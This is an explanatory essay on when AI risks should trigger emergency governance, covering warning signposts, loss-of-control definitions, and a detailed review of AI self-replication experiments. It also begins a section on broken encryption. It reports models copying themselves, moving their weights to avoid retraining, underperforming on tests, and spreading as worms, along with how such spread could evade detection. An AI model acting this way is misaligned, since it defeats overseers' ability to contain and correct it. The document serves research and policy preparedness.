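# When to Declare an AI Emergency: Self-Replication, Broken Encryption and Loss-of-Control Incidents as Warning Signs

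## What it means to switch from routine to emergency governance

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and technical checks meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most of it follows a routine in which a developer tests a model, writes up the results, releases the model and reports what goes wrong afterwards. Emergency governance means departing from that routine, for instance by ordering a model shut down, denying it computing power or invoking a government's crisis powers. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), writing about the US federal government, describe emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats from AI. It is hard to know when such a threat has arrived. Three developments are plausible signs of one: an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other machines, a break in the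 encryption that protects communications and payments, and an incident in which people lose some or all control of an AI system.

### The routine

Routine governance begins inside the companies. Developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, gives a typical promise: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. In 2025 several developers added safeguards, either because a test had triggered an early warning or because they could not rule out that a model had reached the set level.

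Routine governance also includes legal rules. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluations, risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets rules on the transparency of safety frameworks and on incident reporting. The frameworks typically lack the numerical risk thresholds common in aviation or nuclear power, and when the Report appeared in February 2026, there were no standard outside audits of whether companies kept their promises. Even with stricter audits, routine governance would still depend on having enough time to run tests, read reports and fix faults before the next incident.

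### A ladder of emergency measures

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) ranks emergency measures by how much they would harm everyone else. The mildest measures are closer monitoring, isolation of the affected system and automatic kill switches, none of which disrupts more than a single datacentre. At the middle level, authorities disrupt shared infrastructure by shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting network connections and disabling autonomous robots. At the highest level, they switch off power and industrial production. This would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

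Officials who find the lowest level of response inadequate may have to escalate sharply. An incident that spreads beyond one datacentre probably involves many copies of a system, or many systems acting together, so a response limited to two or three sites is unlikely to be enough.

The measures on the ladder differ in how easily they can be reversed as well as in cost. Some work as circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rule that halts US stock trading during a steep fall or the system that rapidly shuts down a nuclear reactor. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, because the danger ends once the systems are separated. If an AI system were actively working against its overseers, officials would instead authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that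 the threat was gone, since a hidden copy could start up again as soon as they lifted the measure. The same network cut might therefore last an hour after an accident but months in response to a hostile system.

Gruetzemacher sets aside the question of how to detect and verify incidents. This matters because the highest level of response requires extremely high confidence that the danger is real, and according to a footnote, that confidence may take time to reach. The framework still needs to explain what evidence should justify escalation.

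### Signposts

One way to settle that evidence beforehand comes from military planning. Around 1990 RAND, a US research institute, was helping the US Army think up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a likely future, which worked badly once the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method RAND developed instead. Planners list the assumptions underlying an existing plan, then pick out those whose failure would force significant changes and could plausibly happen within the planning period. For each of these vulnerable assumptions, they define signposts to watch, "shaping" actions to protect the assumption (or hasten its failure, if that would be welcome) and "hedging" actions to prepare in case it fails anyway.

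They define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". In AI governance, the relevant assumption is that developers and regulators will have time to test systems and to report and correct problems. A signpost is an observable development, named in advance, that shows this assumption no longer holds.

Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which in the 1980s was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the oil and gas market to 35 per cent. Shell's planners worked out what a political thaw would look like and who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought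 Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell then acted as it had planned.

The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is the word "clearly". A good signpost must be both unambiguous and genuine, and Dewar and colleagues found the first condition harder to meet. In one of their scenarios, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. They concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not prove the change beyond doubt. Somebody would still have to judge how many cases were enough, weighed against how many counterexamples. They found signposts for technology easier to identify, because a weapon's first demonstration is visible and usually comes a roughly known time before its use in the field.

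With AI, genuineness may be the harder condition to meet. Models can often recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result can therefore mislead in the way that worried RAND's military planners. It also matters who monitors the signposts. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to assign each one to the body best able to monitor it, and for AI much of that work still falls to the companies that build the models.

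### Indicators, thresholds and triggers

Intelligence agencies developed a related practice separately. During the Cold War their first task was to warn of a surprise attack, and Patton explains in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a declassified Central Intelligence Agency article, that ordinary intelligence reporting could not do this adequately. Analysts therefore developed "indications intelligence", a specialised effort to detect an enemy's intention to attack before the attack came. Another agency article, *Watchman for All Seasons*, distinguishes strategic warning, which comes while an attack is still in preparation, from tactical warning, such as a radar signal that bombers are already on their way. Warning analysts start from what a dangerous actor would have to do first, whereas planners who use signposts start from the weak points of their own policy.

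This tradition has no settled answer to how much evidence is enough. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, recounts a meeting of military planners who all believed that a clear indicator of impending war existed. Each described one, and everyone else disputed it. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) nevertheless applies the method to AI, using a graded warning scale and seven indicators, including deception and self-preservation.

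Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, imagines someone planning a Friday dinner on a restaurant patio, on the assumption that the weather will be fine. Forecasts of rain are the indicator, the kind of thing to watch for. Friday morning's forecast of evening rain is an indication, one documented instance. If the diner decides that a 60 per cent chance of rain at noon is enough to abandon the patio, that figure is the threshold, the level at which the signpost counts as reached. A trigger ties the threshold to a response, so that at 60 per cent the diner phones the restaurant and moves the table indoors. With a threshold but no trigger, the diner would know that the plan had failed but would have no response prepared.

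*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) was an early attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI. It proposes looking for "canaries", early signs that AI is about to change society in large ways, because the effects might be too great to govern after the fact. Experts first name milestones on the way to some transformative development, then draw a map with arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows become the canaries, since progress on them should unlock progress in many other places.

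*Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier study by Cremer and Whittlestone, drew on interviews with 25 experts about what the AI methods of the time could not do. It identified two missing abilities whose arrival might signal faster progress: forming abstract, symbol-like representations, and a flexible memory that can store, retrieve and revise knowledge. The two researchers drew the map of how such milestones depend on one another themselves, and they called the result preliminary. They also warned that knowing which milestones matter most could help people reach them sooner. A government could use these signs to see that faster progress may be coming, perhaps years ahead, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to cut a datacentre's power tonight. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested preparing governance responses for each milestone in advance, but did not write those responses.

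### What counts as loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" is too broad in ordinary use to serve as a threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, points out that a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules has technically escaped control. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a definition nearly as broad, which includes any AI system that departs from rules its designers or operators have set.

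The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" far more narrowly, for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". It leaves out both everyday misbehaviour and the slower process by which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Loss of control in this sense would require three things at once: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Gruetzemacher notes that the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters for planning, because a response plan is worth having in the first case, while only measures taken beforehand can help in the second.

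Between the chatbot and the catastrophe lies a wide range, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide into degrees. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. From a review of 130 works they extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three bands emerged:

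- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the level of economic damage at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be. The example is human extinction.

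Stix and colleagues do not claim that the boundaries are exact, and an outcome in which people survive but never regain control fits awkwardly because it is permanent without being extinction. The bands are still useful for decisions about emergencies. Nobody can respond to strict loss of control after it has happened, so any measure against it has to rest on evidence from the lower bands. In practice, that means asking whether a particular deviation is an isolated fault or an early stage of something worse. It therefore makes sense to keep "loss of control" for the severe cases in the Report's definition and to call the milder ones deviations. Apollo Research warns in its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that confusing the degrees can lead to overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

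### Three warning signs of different kinds

Researchers can ask a model to copy itself to another machine inside a closed test environment and record how far it gets, long before any model does so without being asked. Like the weapons demonstration in RAND's scenarios, such a test provides fairly concrete evidence with some lead time. The emergency would be uncontrolled replication, which nobody has authorised and nobody can readily stop. A successful test harms nobody and shows only that one precondition for that emergency is in place.

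If a person or an AI system finds a practical way to break a widely used cipher, everyone who relies on that cipher becomes less safe. An AI system that finds one may have done exactly what its operators asked. People who know the method could still use it after the system was shut down, so most of Gruetzemacher's ladder, which works by depriving an AI system of machines, networks and power, would not address the problem. The urgent task would be to replace the encryption. Discoverers may also have strong reasons to keep quiet, which makes this signpost easy to miss.

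A loss-of-control incident happens at a particular time and place and usually affects somebody. It is the most direct of the three warning signs because it shows what a system did under real conditions. The detection delay runs from the start of the incident until someone able to respond finds out. A single incident, like a single UN intervention, is hard to interpret because it may be an oddity or the start of a pattern.

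Of these warning signs, loss of control has the clearest place in law. According to Stix and colleagues, SB 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report, the EU's Code of Practice treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate its likelihood. These duties to monitor and report belong to routine governance. China has gone further in one respect. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The listing makes AI a recognised subject for emergency planning, but it does not specify what evidence would start a response. None of these provisions, as described, fully defines a trigger for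 emergency action, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should lead to an emergency response.

### Two ways to be wrong

A trigger can fail by missing a real emergency or by raising a false alarm. If the response is limited, a false alarm might interrupt a company's service for a day. The most drastic shutdowns could kill people, which is why Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic circuit breakers for them. Stix and colleagues also fear that "crying wolf" over minor failures would lead people to regard loss of control as a remote and speculative worry.

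Late detection is the opposite error, in which the danger is real but nobody able to respond learns of it in time. The consequences get worse as the delay grows. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has broken free but still depends on computers that people can identify and switch off. Once it has spread to other machines, mild measures no longer work, and officials must choose between much harsher ones and none. Somani and colleagues similarly argue that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. Waiting for better evidence lowers the risk of a false alarm, but it can also mean missing the period in which a mild response would have worked.

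## Self-replication: what tests show and what uncontrolled spread would look like

Late detection matters more for self-replication than for most AI incidents, because each unnoticed copy can make more copies. Most evidence so far comes from tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.

How much a self-replication test proves depends on what the researchers asked the model to do and how much they helped. The evidence can be sorted into four levels. At the first, a model completes single steps of the process in a test, such as getting an AI model to run on an unfamiliar machine. At the second, it produces a full working copy of itself after someone tells it to. At the third, it tries to copy itself without being asked. At the fourth, copies spread through real computers and nobody can readily stop them. The first two levels are evidence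 of what a model is able to do, while the third is evidence of what it is inclined to do. Uncontrolled spread would require the ability to replicate, either the inclination or a person who gives the instruction, and enough poorly protected machines.

To work on a new machine, a copy of an AI system needs the model's weights, the numbers acquired in training, which make up most of the system's size. It also needs software to run the model and a "harness", the program through which the model issues commands and reads the results. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) counts a copy only if it is running, has the same functions as the original and does not depend on the original to survive. Most tests use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a model needs access to its own weights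 to copy itself. A model that runs only on its developer's servers normally has no such access, and the developer can stop every copy by shutting down the servers.

### Single steps

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench (2025) to measure the steps of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, taking a model's weights from where they are stored, installing the model on new computers and staying there for long periods. They tested five leading models and judged that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families.

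That score was easier to reach than it looks, because a task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 50 per cent chance of passing a task this way would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time on a single attempt. A real replicator would also have to complete the steps in order, but RepliBench scored them separately.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could install an AI model on cheap, unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters (the usual measure of size), which is small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, it installed a different model of similar size. The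 result is therefore evidence of skill at installation, and it stays on the lowest rung.

The researchers also tested whether household gadgets could run a useful model. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so a hundred-word answer would take around five minutes. Because people divided and installed the model, the experiment shows what the hardware can run but not what a model could do on its own.

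### Full copies made on instruction

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, published the first of the larger end-to-end tests in March 2025. They put 32 open-weight models into the same harness and gave each one ten trials. They instructed each model to replicate itself in a second "container", a lightweight simulated computer on the same physical server. A trial succeeded if the copy was running at the end and answered a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in seven of their ten trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

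The researchers removed what would normally be the hardest part by giving the systems the login details for the second container, which came with a powerful AI chip, so no system had to break into anything. But they left some necessary software off the installation list to see whether the systems would notice. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent.

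The Fudan results conflicted with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own, stronger models on similar tasks and found they could complete only a few. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to draw out what the models could do, and say that neither company published enough about its harness for anyone to check. If they are right, reassuring results are harder to rely on, because a low score may reflect a poor harness as much as a weak model.

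In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, added a break-in to the replication test. They placed an agent, an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps, on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. Given one instruction, the agent had to find the weakness, take control of the second machine and leave a working model there. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a working copy on that first target. The two columns differ because models sometimes refused the task.

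| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

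The rise within the Claude family took nine months. However, the Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. By the Fudan definition, only the two Qwen models replicated themselves. The others did the same work to copy a different model, which still matters because an agent that can do that could presumably copy itself if it obtained its own weights. The gap between the columns offers little protection with open-weight models. Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safety training by training it further.

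The researchers also found that a copy could make further copies, though less often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts on a second target and 6 per cent on a third, again leaving out refusals. In a separate demonstration, they started the smaller Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a prepared machine in the United States and installed itself there. The copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India, where the researchers ended the test. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening. A single completed chain shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how often it would happen.

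Real targets would be harder than Palisade's. Each test target had one simple weakness, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also knew its target's address, and the target had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, but they did not test this search.

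In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested the search for targets on a small scale. Their worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, used an open-weight model to plan a separate approach to each target. They released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, from servers to household devices, without telling it which weaknesses the machines had. Over 15 week-long runs, the worm on average took full control of 23 machines and set up copies on 20. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Individual attempts often failed, but the surviving copies kept trying until one succeeded.

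All 33 machines had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences, so targets were easy for the worm to find. Small devices could not hold the model, so copies of the worm on them had to send their questions to copies on better-equipped machines. The researchers also built an elaborate harness that gave the model technical knowledge it lacked, so they measured the ability of the model and harness together. Someone with less expertise might get much less out of the same model.

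Zhou and Freeman's end-to-end test comes closest to the household case. They simulated eight Android devices and planted a worm on one, instructed to find the others and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four trials out of five, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Stronger models could also complete the process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, these smaller models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent.

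The simulated devices accepted connections without any login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound. The test also fell short of self-replication, because GLM-5.2 was spreading a smaller model, which had 8 billion parameters according to 量子位. GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a TV box. To self-replicate across household devices, a small model would have to do the work that GLM-5.2 did in this test.

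Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after. Anyone with a similar test can check the forecast by running that test on the small models available in January 2027. But the forecast extends a trend on a test without real security barriers. A small model that passed would have shown that it can copy itself when instructed to. To spread outside the test, it would still have to get past logins and firewalls and deal with owners who shut down their machines.

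Each group's test omitted a different obstacle. Fudan's researchers supplied the password, Palisade's supplied the address, Guan and colleagues filled their network with weak machines, and Anthropic's researchers left access open. None of the four tests required a model to find, enter and establish itself on defended machines it knew nothing about.

### Attempts nobody asked for

Evidence that AI systems are inclined to copy themselves is weaker, and much of it depends on what counts as an instruction to do so. Pan and colleagues gave one system a notice that its operators would permanently shut it down and replace it with a new version. They told it to analyse the notice and try to keep the system running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. They describe this as happening "without explicit instructions", and nobody had mentioned copying, but they had given the system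 a goal that copying itself would serve. A human technician with the same orders might well have made a backup. The case falls somewhere between an instructed copy and an unprompted attempt.

In a similar experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control over a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate themselves. In another, by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), Claude 3 Opus learned from training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to move its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison condition. The difference suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on particular circumstances, and that a model may show almost none of it until they arise.

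Air and colleagues report that AISI, by contrast, has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, although the replication abilities it measured rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This is the best evidence that models able to replicate will not necessarily try to. It would be stronger if models could not tell when they were being tested.

The distinction between self-replicating malware and self-replicating AI can easily blur, as a case from August 2026 shows. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model received competing goals for the same piece of software. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. A program that copies itself is less serious than an AI system that does, but nobody had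 asked the agents to use one, and Anthropic had designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already observed in real use.

An unprompted attempt to self-replicate inside a sandbox is what warning analysts call an indication, and gives the developer good reason to find the cause and perhaps hold back a release. Routine governance can handle both. The same attempt by an agent with access to real machines would call for a faster response, because someone would have to confirm that it had failed.

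### How fast copies could multiply

If every copy goes on making copies at a steady pace, the number after *t* days is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the number at the start and *d* is the doubling time in days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double over a matter of days. Suppose it starts on 10 devices and doubles every 3 days. A detection delay of 9 days allows three doublings, which gives 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 copies. A delay of 30 days allows ten doublings and gives 10,240.

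The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody has measured outside a test. Over the same 30 days, a doubling time of 6 days gives 320 copies, and a doubling time of 1.5 days gives about 10 million. Officials who learned of a loose replicator on the first day would have little idea how fast it was doubling. Their most useful early task might be to count infected machines twice, a few days apart, to estimate it.

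By the same formula, a doubling time of 3 days means the number of copies grows by about 26 per cent a day, so defenders would have to remove roughly a fifth of all copies daily just to keep the number level. Removing a larger share would shrink an outbreak of any size, but with a smaller share it would keep growing even if defenders cleaned a large number of machines.

Real growth would be slower than the formula implies, and would slow further over time. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes for each replication. Ten copies that doubled every hour would number 168 million after a day, but Guan and colleagues estimate that only millions of the kinds of chip they used have been shipped, and most of those are protected by some defence. The worm in their experiment was also limited by the number of machines available. It spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, and another doubling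 would have required about 40 machines on a network of 33.

Many attempts would fail, as most did in Palisade's tests even against undefended targets. Copying the weights would take time, especially over a home connection, because the larger Qwen model was about 119 gigabytes. Copies would waste effort on machines that other copies had already taken over, unless they coordinated as Guan's did. Owners would restart, update or throw away infected devices without knowing they were infected.

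A count of devices can also overstate the number of working systems. If a model needs 15 TV boxes, then 150 infected boxes hold ten copies. Kimwolf, a network of gadgets hijacked by ordinary malware, exceeded two million devices at its peak. 量子位 relays a calculation that two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output of roughly 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips common in AI datacentres. Renting that much computing power would cost between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote. Spreading through household devices would therefore add little to a model's computing power and would mainly make it hard to switch off.

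### Who would notice first

Cloud providers are in the best position to detect and stop the spread of a large model, because it needs specialised chips and most of those are in datacentres. Datacentre operators can see when a customer's machines suddenly run at full load or start serving an AI model that the customer never installed, and they can cut those machines off. Network operators can observe more machines, but in less detail. They might see very large transfers between machines that had never communicated before, or one machine probing thousands of others in turn.

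Sites that distribute models could also help detect an outbreak. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose, unprompted by the researchers, to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for open-weight models, instead of copying them from the previous machine. An outbreak that spread this way would leave fewer large transfers between victims but a long record of downloads at Hugging Face.

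Security researchers also run decoy servers, computers put online as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so almost any visitor is worth examining. A replicator that searched the internet widely would probably reach a decoy early, and the decoy could record its commands and perhaps capture a whole copy. The owners of infected devices would be the least help, because they could easily mistake a slow, warm TV box for a cheaply made one.

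None of these signs is conclusive alone. Air and colleagues list four difficulties. Their agents moved the weights in several ways, and no two copies had quite the same setup, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Companies that use AI routinely make large transfers and start new model servers. The copies also appeared faster than people usually respond. According to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, which in the example above is long enough for 10 copies to become about 100.

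Investigators would next need to distinguish the replicator from ordinary malware. A conventional worm is a small program that uses the same few methods everywhere. An AI replicator has to bring or download gigabytes of weights, and its records would show it reading error messages and changing its approach, so its actions would differ from machine to machine. The strongest sign is a model running on the victim's own hardware. Criminals can also direct malware with an AI model rented over the internet, but the company providing the model can cut them off.

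It would be harder to tell whether a person had released the AI. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed the original instruction to the next, so investigators who captured a copy could have read it. An instruction to spread would point to a person. If the instruction was for an unrelated job and the records showed that the model chose to copy itself, an agent acting on its own would be more likely. Account records for the first infected machine would help confirm this. This evidence would not be proof, because a person could plant an innocent instruction and an agent could write new ones for its copies.

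Whether a person ordered the spread or the model started it unprompted would make little difference to containment in the first few days, since the same machines need cleaning either way. On a strict definition, a criminal's worm is not uncontrolled, because its maker authorised it, but that does not make it less dangerous if the maker cannot recall it. The origin matters much more when deciding whether to keep running the model elsewhere. If a person gave the order, the model's other users have done nothing wrong and can carry on. If the model acted unprompted, every other agent built on it becomes suspect, and there is a case for halting them all.

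### Is the threat new?

Some security specialists doubt that the tests show much. In comments quoted by Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, pointed out that in the Anthropic study the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to demonstrate the claim in its title.

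Kurtzer is right about the setup, and his objection refutes any suggestion that small models can already do this. It also weakens the forecast, because progress on an easy test may not carry over to a hard one. The complaint about instructions is less convincing, because a criminal who wanted a worm would tell it to spread, so a test of deliberate release should include that instruction. The missing login is a more serious flaw in Anthropic's test, but less so in Palisade's and Guan's, where the agents had to get in by themselves.

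Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and the history of ordinary malware supports that view. Guan and colleagues recall that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Both spread far faster than a replicator that doubles every three days. Saxton's home experiment suggests that models small enough for the cheapest hardware can be unreliable. When he ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

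Guan and colleagues reply that patching would not stop an AI-driven worm the way it stops a conventional one, which relies on a fixed set of flaws. Their worm worked out a new approach when one failed, and it used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. With an open-weight model, there is also no company that could withdraw the service. Zhou and Freeman likewise stress that their imagined replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices without a programmer's help.

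The reply is sound, but it matters more to some victims than to others. A patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya was available months before either struck. Organisations that patch slowly were already exposed to worms that use no AI, so AI adds only moderately to their risk. Those that patch within weeks have been fairly safe until now and stand to lose most from a worm that exploits a flaw within days of a published warning. An AI worm would also have some disadvantages compared with WannaCry, because it would be larger, need more powerful machines and leave more traces.

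### Evidence that spread is out of control

Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and none of these tests put a copy on a machine outside the researchers' control. Governments would therefore have to define the highest level without an example.

Investigators could start with a captured copy. They would need to find it on a machine whose owner had not agreed to host it, disconnect it from everything else and confirm that it still worked. A running model proves little by itself, because companies and hobbyists run the same open-weight models, and cloud software routinely starts extra copies of an authorised model when demand rises. Investigators would also need records showing that the copy came from another one, on a machine with a different owner, and that it had gone on to produce a third without commands from a person.

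Those findings would establish that an AI system was replicating in the world, but not that nobody could stop it, since a few dozen copies on one provider's servers might be removed in an afternoon. Spread would be uncontrolled if the number of copies kept rising while competent people tried to remove them. A reasonable threshold would be that two bodies with separate sources of data, such as a large cloud provider and a national cybersecurity agency, both find the number still growing a week after coordinated removal began.

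How severe the response should be would depend on the harm the copies could do and the hardware they need, as well as their number. AISI describes outcomes ranging from a minor annoyance, comparable to a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Ten copies inside hospital networks could justify more drastic action than 10,000 on TV boxes. If the replicator needs datacentre chips, switching off the affected clusters could end the outbreak. But switching off datacentre clusters to stop a replicator that runs on household devices would do great damage for almost no benefit, and network operators and device makers would have to do most of the containment.

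Someone would also have to be watching for replication, and the leading developers have less reason to do so than before, since Anthropic and OpenAI no longer hold back a model's release because it can replicate. Outside bodies would probably have to find the first copy and decide how to respond. They would have to act before they had full proof, because a replicator that doubles every three days grows fivefold in the week it takes to learn that removal is failing. The measures at the bottom of Gruetzemacher's ladder, closer monitoring and isolation of the affected machines, are mild enough to begin when the first copy is confirmed.

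## Broken encryption: which discoveries would count as an emergency

An order to isolate infected machines is useful only if its recipients can tell that it is genuine. On a computer network, they usually rely on cryptography for that. A break in the cryptography could therefore both cause an emergency and hamper the response.

### What the keys protect

In public-key cryptography, each user has a pair of linked numbers. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but reading it requires the private key. The owner can also sign a file with the private key, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Encryption and signatures are safe only while working out a private key from its public key takes impractically long. For RSA, the oldest such system still in wide use, that means splitting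 a very large number into its prime factors. For elliptic-curve systems, as Physics World explains, it means finding a secret number that connects two points on a curve.

Someone who could work out other people's private keys could read their messages and impersonate them. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists some of what cryptography protects, including bank logins, private calls, cars and a city's electricity grid. Impersonation may be the greater danger. Phones and computers install an update if it carries its maker's signature, so a forged signature could put an attacker's program on every device that trusts that maker. A forger could also impersonate a bank's customers and order transfers from their accounts.

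AI companies that encrypt their stored model weights typically use AES, a symmetric cipher, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. A break in public-key cryptography would not expose those files directly, but an attacker could forge the credentials of an employee or server with permission to open them. That would remove one of the barriers that keep closed models from copying themselves. An attacker could also forge official messages, ordering an unaffected datacentre to shut down or telling one that hosts a replicator that the danger has passed. Responders would need a way to communicate that does not depend on the broken system, such as phone calls between people who know each other or codewords agreed in advance.

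### What "broken" can mean

Cryptographers call a cipher broken once someone finds an attack that takes less work than its designers claimed it would, even if the attack is impractical. An emergency plan needs a finer scale than broken or not broken.

| Grade | What someone has found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faulty implementation | A mistake in software that uses a sound cipher | Patch the software and replace any exposed keys |
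| 2. Outdated key size | An affordable attack on keys that standards bodies have already retired | Find the remaining old keys and replace them by a near deadline |
| 3. Faster method on paper | An attack on a current standard that nobody could afford to run | Have outsiders check it, and prepare a replacement |
| 4. Demonstrated break | A recovered private key or forged signature at a key size in current use | Replace the cipher as an emergency, and hold back the method meanwhile |
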